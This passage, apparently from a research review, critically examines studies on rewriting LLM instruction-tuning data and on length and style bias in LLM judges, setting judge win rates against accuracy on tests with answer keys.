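The gains could still come from longer reasoning and not from layout, because the reformatted GSM8K answers were two and a half times as long as the originals. To separate the two, the team had GPT-3.5 write step-by-step explanations without the ReAlign format. In this table, each model's accuracy is on the test set that belongs to its training data:

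| Training answers | Tokens per training answer | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, original | 131 | 46.77 | 61.25 |
| GSM8K, explanations | 342 | 48.60 | 53.37 |
| GSM8K, ReAlign | 328 | 56.63 | 68.16 |
| MATH, original | 244 | 6.14 | 13.18 |
| MATH, explanations | 294 | 7.30 | 13.94 |
| MATH, ReAlign | 375 | 7.14 | 15.30 |

On GSM8K, the explanations were slightly longer than ReAlign's answers, but they raised LLaMA's score by less than two points and lowered Mistral's by eight. So longer reasoning alone doesn't explain ReAlign's gain, and neither does having a stronger model rewrite the answers, since GPT-3.5 wrote both sets. On the harder MATH problems, the two kinds of answer did about equally well.

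The team's conclusion that a well-organised format matters more than explanation goes a little too far, because the sample explanation they gave GPT-3.5 is also a numbered list. The test therefore compares two layouts that also differ in wording. The sample explanation, for instance, restates the problem at the start and comments on the result at the end, which may make it less useful to learn from.

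They also tried two variants of the ReAlign format and concluded that the layouts people find most natural work best. The variant that separated words from calculations scored 55.57% with LLaMA and 62.09% with Mistral. The variant that put special marks around equations scored 57.01% and 63.61%, slightly better than standard ReAlign for LLaMA. For Mistral, standard ReAlign scored 68.16% in this experiment, at least 4.5 points above both variants, but 62.47% in the main results, which is between the two variants. These two scores are meant to measure the same thing, but they differ by 5.69 points, more than standard ReAlign's lead over the better variant in this experiment.

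None of this settles how much of the AlpacaEval gain is real. In the maths experiments, every answer changed and most became much longer, but in the general datasets more than two-thirds of the answers were unchanged.

### Refined answers and the length of the output

Hao Zhao, who also led the length-controlled test of URIAL, had earlier worked on rewritten training data. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, took the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca and had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise each one and write a better version with the same content. The prompt suggests changing the level of detail or adding bullet points. They did the same with Evol-Instruct, and they report the length of the trained models' own answers. The win rates are raw ones against GPT-4 Turbo:

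| Base model and data | Win rate, plain → refined | Characters per answer | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.16 → 6.00 | 1,810 → 1,732 | −4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Evol-Instruct | 4.09 → 5.12 | 1,866 → 1,289 | −31% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 7.13 → 11.74 | 937 → 1,170 | +25% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 4.80 → 8.44 | 1,104 → 1,646 | +49% |

The first row is good evidence that refinement does more than lengthen answers, since the win rate nearly doubled while the average answer got slightly shorter. Length could explain part of the gains in the last two rows. The gain for Evol-Instruct is small enough that it could be due to chance.

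Zhao and colleagues offer a further, weaker argument. They doubled the maximum answer length, and for their best Llama-2-7B model the average rose from 1,801 to 2,478 characters while the win rate fell by 0.05 points. But only answers that had hit the old limit could grow, and a small model that writes that much is probably repeating itself. Adding repetition to an answer that was already losing is little evidence of how the judge treats ordinary differences in length. A few very long answers also inflate the averages for this model, so its typical answers are shorter than the table suggests.

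The researchers consider their checks on length bias conclusive. But two of the main ones, a comparison at matched lengths and a vote by people told to ignore length, used the model trained on the plain long answers, so they support choosing long examples but not rewriting them. A record of one refined model during training is more relevant to rewriting. After an early phase, the model's answers grew shorter with each pass through the data, while its win rate kept rising.

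*TACOS* (2025), a study of how to choose training examples, applies a similar refinement to 1,000 Alpaca answers. It reports a raw win rate of 8.12% for Llama-2-7B on the same benchmark, higher than the 6.00% in the first row.

Length is a much more serious problem in *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In this method, ChatGPT rewrites both the questions and the answers, and the model in training keeps a new version only if certain statistics improve. The original AlpacaEval compares models with an older OpenAI model whose answers average only 307 characters. On this test, a 7B model trained on the rewritten Alpaca data won 79.58% of comparisons, while the original Alpaca model won 26.46%. But the new model's answers were more than three times as long, averaging 1,353 characters against 396, and the two may not have started from the same base model, so the 53-point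 gain can't be read as a gain in quality alone.

Li, Chen and colleagues also had people compare a model trained on rewritten WizardLM data with the original WizardLM. The new model won 57 comparisons, tied 23 and lost 28. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 150, tied 40 and lost 28. Leaving out ties, the new model won 67% of the time with people and 84% with GPT-4. The two judges may have seen different questions, but people seem to have shared GPT-4's preference for the rewritten style, though less strongly. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the answers, and rewriting only the questions did little.

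### Raw and length-controlled gains side by side

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the only study with both kinds of win rate. For each web page, Nguyen and colleagues had a model write a question that the page could answer. A second model filtered out pages that matched their questions poorly. Llama-2-70B-chat then rewrote each remaining page as an assistant's answer, with instructions to copy text where possible and to try not to add facts.

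It didn't always follow its instructions. One web text is a single sentence in which Apple announces its purchase of the music app Shazam. The rewritten version has a headline, eight paragraphs, and quotations from two chief executives that aren't in the original. On average, though, rewriting shortened the filtered texts from 499 tokens to 468.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on each version and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo with two judges. The gains are in percentage points:

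| Comparison | Judge | Raw gain | Controlled gain | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pages, rewritten or not | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 | −0.03 | none |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 3.23 | 1.43 | 44% |
| Unfiltered rewritten pages or filtered original pages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.73 | 96% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 5.71 | 3.88 | 68% |
| Rewritten pages or answers written from scratch | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.10 | 0.10 | 9% |
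| | Claude 3 Opus | 1.36 | 0.05 | 4% |

The first comparison is the cleanest, because the questions are the same and only the answers differ. With Claude as the judge, a little under half of the raw gain remained after the control. With GPT-4 Turbo, the raw gain was too small for that share to be meaningful. A raw win rate of about 12% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so only the first two raw gains with Claude stand out from sampling error. The only controlled gain that does is the 3.88 in the second comparison, where the questions differ as well as the answers. Nguyen and colleagues thought the gaps too small to emphasise and put these results in an appendix.

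The main results use the original AlpacaEval, where rewriting the filtered pages raised the raw win rate from 87.42% to 91.74%. Rewriting therefore added 4.3 points against an old model that gives short answers, but 0.2 against GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The choice of opponent and judge affected the gain more than length control did.

The third comparison concerns the claim in the paper's abstract that rewriting web pages beats having the same model write answers from scratch. Both kinds of answer are in an assistant's style, so the comparison tests the value of the web content. With length control, the advantage of rewriting almost disappeared for both judges. This is surprising because the answers written from scratch were longer, at 567 tokens, which should have led the model trained on them to write more and length control to favour the model trained on rewritten pages.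 Perhaps the first model's own answers were not longer.

### Studies with only controlled win rates

Two other studies give only controlled win rates, but these can still show whether rewriting helps at equal length. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also turns web pages into training data. In one branch of the method, GPT-4o mini answers a question and then refines its answer using the original page. Without the refinement, the controlled win rate of a Llama-3-8B model fell from 34.17% to 31.61%. Refinement adds facts from the page, so the 2.6-point drop doesn't measure the effect of style.

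Jiang and colleagues also compared their method with one that uses the web text itself as the answer. Using the same pages, and with Llama-3-70B as the writer for both, the two methods had length-controlled win rates of 25.33% and 5.24%. This 20-point gap is by far the largest length-controlled gain from rewritten data in these studies. The answers don't explain the whole gap, because two-thirds of the examples in the better dataset also have a different kind of question, one that asks the model to rework a page in some way.

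*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to isolating style. Three chat models rewrote human answers from LIMA and had to keep the meaning unchanged. Li, Hua and colleagues dropped the questions where a rewrite differed too much from the human answer in how predictable it was, which left 407. Llama-3-8B then had these controlled win rates, with Llama-3-70B as the judge:

| Who rewrote or wrote the answers | Human answers | Rewritten human answers | Answers from scratch |
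|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.93 | 3.64 | 5.67 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 1.93 | 3.96 | 6.25 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 1.93 | 3.77 | 6.22 |

Rewording roughly doubled the win rate with all three models, although GPT-4 rated samples of the rewritten answers as about equal to the human ones in helpfulness and correctness. The rewritten answers also had fewer bullets, headings and bold passages per sentence than the human ones, so the gain doesn't seem to come from copying markdown. Li, Hua and colleagues attribute it to consistency, since one model writes more uniformly than many people do. The judge, Llama-3-70B, may also have rated text higher for reading like a chat model's. Having the same models write answers from scratch gave about twice the gain, so rewording accounts for a little under half of the difference between human and machine-written training answers. All of these models still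 lost more than nine in ten comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

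## Tests with checkable answers

A test with right answers, such as the arithmetic problems on which ReAlign raised accuracy, has no judge's verdict to correct for length. There is much less evidence on restyled demonstrations: URIAL's MT-Bench scores by subject, and a small set of objective questions for RIDE. Three broader studies from 2023 and 2024 found that people and LLM judges can strongly prefer a model that is no better, or even worse, at questions with right answers. But restyling was meant to make a base model's existing knowledge usable, not to add any, so flat scores on such tests don't refute the case for it.

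### URIAL's scores by subject

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports MT-Bench scores by category, with eight categories of ten questions each. The scores run from 1 to 10 and cover both turns of each conversation. "Tuned" means the developer's chat version of the same model.

| Category | Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL | Tuned | Mistral-7B-v0.2, URIAL | Tuned | GPT-4 base, URIAL | Tuned |
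|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.25 | 6.50 | 3.35 | 3.40 | 5.98 | 6.80 |
| Coding | 4.35 | 6.40 | 3.80 | 5.45 | 5.55 | 8.55 |
| Reasoning | 3.95 | 5.70 | 4.50 | 6.50 | 6.90 | 9.00 |
| Extraction | 5.95 | 8.78 | 7.45 | 8.50 | 8.20 | 9.38 |
| Science | 8.00 | 8.60 | 7.43 | 9.30 | 6.45 | 9.70 |
| Humanities | 9.00 | 9.80 | 8.95 | 9.90 | 5.93 | 9.95 |
| Role-play | 6.95 | 9.00 | 6.70 | 8.65 | 6.90 | 8.90 |
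| Writing | 7.60 | 9.20 | 7.98 | 9.40 | 6.10 | 9.65 |

With URIAL, Llama-3.1-8B nearly matched its tuned version on humanities questions but scored only half as high on maths. We would expect this if the prompt taught the model to write like an assistant without making it better at solving problems. The model even had some help with maths, since one of the three examples in this version of URIAL is a worked GSM8K problem.

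The other two models don't fit that explanation. Mistral's maths score with URIAL was almost the same as its tuned version's, while its humanities score was nearly a point lower. GPT-4's base model scored within a point of tuned GPT-4 on maths but four points lower on humanities. The maths gap probably depends on how much maths the developer taught the model during tuning. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, the role-play gap is as large as the coding gap.

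Part of each gap also comes from follow-up questions. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 6.95 in the first turn to 5.31 in the second. GPT-4 is still the judge, so its preferences can affect these scores, although a wrong sum is easier to spot than a weak essay. The biggest limitation is that the breakdown has no scores for base models without URIAL, so it can't show whether any of URIAL's gain over them came from better maths.

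### RIDE on objective questions

Hua and colleagues picked MT-Bench questions with a definite answer, such as calculations, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark each model's answers as true, false or uncertain. They don't state how many questions they used, but every percentage for a single turn is a multiple of five, which suggests 20 questions, or 40 answers per model over the two turns.

| Base model | URIAL, correct | RIDE_f, correct | Extra correct answers, if 40 in all |
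|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.0% | 27.5% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.5% | 42.5% | 4 |
| OLMo-7B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 2 |

If that count is right, RIDE_f's lead is nine answers out of 120. A lead that small could well be chance, although RIDE_f was ahead on all three models.

GPT-4o's scores by category give this result mixed support. On Mistral-7B, where accuracy rose most, GPT-4o scored RIDE_f the same as URIAL for maths and reasoning, and slightly lower for coding and extraction. RIDE_f's higher overall score on that model came entirely from humanities, science, role-play and writing. On Llama-2-7B, scores rose most for maths and reasoning, and fell for humanities and writing.

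Comparing RIDE with URIAL can't show whether RIDE's three-part layout improved the models' reasoning, as Hua and colleagues claim, because URIAL's answers have much the same layout. Answering that would require a comparison with plain examples, which this test didn't include.

### Models that imitate ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from a site where users share their conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated around 70% of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's verdicts showed the same trends.

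On tests with right answers, the same training brought no improvement. The models did no better than before on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) or HumanEval (programming problems), and they did worse on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
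| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The fine-tuned models came much closer to it in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after, while a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model explain how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. Both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but every difference the imitation model lists is wrong or doubtful.

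Gudibande and colleagues conclude that style misled the crowd workers. This is probably partly true, but the raters also responded to ability. Larger base models got better ratings and test scores, while more ChatGPT data improved neither. The raters' prompts also differed from the benchmark questions and included no coding, so a model that knows less than ChatGPT could have answered many of them equally well.

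The format of the answers may also explain part of the drop on Natural Questions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a model that put the right name in a friendly sentence could lose the point. Training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions did raise accuracy, and those answers were only a few words long. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a tension between conversational training and the format of such tests.

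### Judge scores beside knowledge and safety

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared rankings of eight leading models and found that rankings based on preference only partly match rankings based on right answers. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with right answers, correlated at 0.94. Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an LLM judge, correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. Correlations between the two kinds of ranking were only 0.40 to 0.68.

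The abstract's conclusion from this, that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures, is too strong. With eight models, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9.

A better part of the study compares fine-tuned 8B models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). Feuer and colleagues combined existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety into a benchmark of about 152,000 questions with known answers. The arrows show the change after DPO:

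| Data for the first round of fine-tuning | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

All three models gained with the judge and lost one or two points of knowledge, which is more than the margin of error of half a point. The changes in instruction following are too small to count, since the margin there is about 3.5 points. Safety clearly improved only for Magpie. (For UltraChat, an appendix gives 46.8 after DPO instead of 48.5, which would make the change a loss.)

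After DPO, the Magpie model scored more than three times as high as the Tülu model on Arena-Hard-Auto but lower on knowledge, instruction following and safety. The judge's scores were not adjusted for style, so it is unclear how much style control would have reduced the Magpie model's lead.

Feuer and colleagues also edited the Magpie model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
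|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible, with all facts kept | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Of the tests in these studies, the third row comes closest to stripping the style from finished answers and scoring them again. Shortening alone lowered the score by nearly two-thirds, even though the judge had instructions not to favour longer answers. The comparison with factual errors is less fair than it looks because the edits differed so much in size. In a long answer about building a chatbot, the planted error reversed a single piece of advice on formatting data, while the sarcastic and shortened versions changed nearly every sentence. A 13% drop in score for one wrong sentence isn't obviously too small.

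They also had four judges give separate scores for five criteria. Style had a 0.999 correlation with the overall score, which they take as a sign that judges put style first. But completeness (0.963) and correctness (0.881) also correlated strongly. The judges' instructions also make this interpretation doubtful, because they define good style as avoiding long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. The Magpie model, which the judge ranked top, wrote answers with those features. The judges may have given a high style score to whichever answer they already preferred.

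### Style after 100 examples, reasoning after thousands

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general chat examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either GSM8K or questions that take two steps to answer. They then had GPT-4o choose between the chat-trained and the task-trained model's answers to questions that had an answer key.

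| Test | Accuracy, chat-trained | Accuracy, task-trained | GPT-4o preferred chat-trained | GPT-4o preferred task-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4o usually preferred the chat-trained model to the task-trained model, which was three times as accurate. The task-trained model answered 46.5% of the questions correctly but won or tied on fewer than 16%, so it must have lost with a right answer on at least 31%. The chat-trained model answered only 14.7% correctly, so GPT-4o must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the questions.

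The look of the answers may explain why the same judge preferred the more accurate model on the two-step questions but not on GSM8K. The GSM8K training answers are terse, with asterisks between each question and its solution, and the result stands alone after a row of hash signs. The answers to the two-step questions use ordinary phrases such as "The final answer is". The chat-trained model's 14.7% may also be too low if the scoring program looked for hash signs that the model had never learned to write. In that case, GPT-4o preferred fewer wrong answers than the 16% suggests.

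Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as the number of training examples grows. Across maths, coding, instruction following and two-step questions, accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell sharply after 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall through the full set, which is 7,500 examples for GSM8K.

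The paper's further argument from correlations is weaker. Total maths mistakes correlated slightly more with reasoning errors ($r^2$ = 0.98) than with formatting errors (0.93), but both figures are very high and appear to rest on only four versions of the model. The different shapes of the two curves are better evidence that style and reasoning improve at different speeds.

### Making existing knowledge usable

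The superficial alignment hypothesis, which the LIMA study proposed in 2023, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before tuning, and that tuning then teaches it what format to use with people. If so, restyling the tuning data should leave knowledge scores flat. Gudibande and colleagues agree with much of this. They describe fine-tuning as a way to train a model to draw on knowledge it already has, and they recommend building better base models. Their results refute the idea that imitation lets a small model catch up with ChatGPT, but a better style could still make the small model more useful.

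Raghavendra and colleagues found some evidence for this defence. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and wrote questions that required the event and one further fact, such as "Who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023?" With the event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% correctly. After fine-tuning on LIMA's chat examples, which were presumably unrelated to the events, it answered 48% correctly. With 100 questions, that gain is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Training on two-step questions raised accuracy to 71%, so the chat examples produced only part of the possible improvement.

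Two later studies reach similar conclusions with different methods. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates what it calls the superficial part of alignment tuning and adds only that part to a base model. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the resulting model still did worse than the fully tuned model on grade-school maths and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

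Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply to critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues by giving the hypothesis a precise form. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the model's weights. $P$ is a program that can run the model, and its length includes any prompt, training data or changes to the weights. URIAL's 671 words would add roughly four kilobytes to that length. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a short program is enough once it has access to a pretrained model.

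In tests on maths, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some tasks. But models that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best scores. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same level. This would explain how a base model could be able to do maths even though a prompt as short as URIAL fails to bring out most of that ability.

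These lengths are upper limits, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program and a shorter one may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high its score, for the adaptation to count as superficial, which makes the hypothesis easier to measure but harder to refute.

### What an answer key can settle

A rise in accuracy, like ReAlign's, is the easiest result to interpret, because a judge's preferences can't produce it. When accuracy falls while the judge's score rises, as with knowledge in the DPO models, the judge's score is a poor guide to the ability being tested, though it may still reflect something else that users value.

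If accuracy stays flat on a test with enough questions to detect a change, that is evidence against a claim that the model knows more or reasons better. But flat accuracy is equally consistent with answers that are easier to understand and answers that only look better. A study of URIAL could resolve some of the uncertainty by running the same base model on GSM8K and Natural Questions with plain and restyled examples, using the same decoding settings and accepting a right answer in any format. The URIAL paper, the RIDE paper and the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test.

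Even that experiment would not measure clarity or tone. If someone marked the renewable-energy answers against a list of energy sources, the plain list and the restyled answer would get the same mark.
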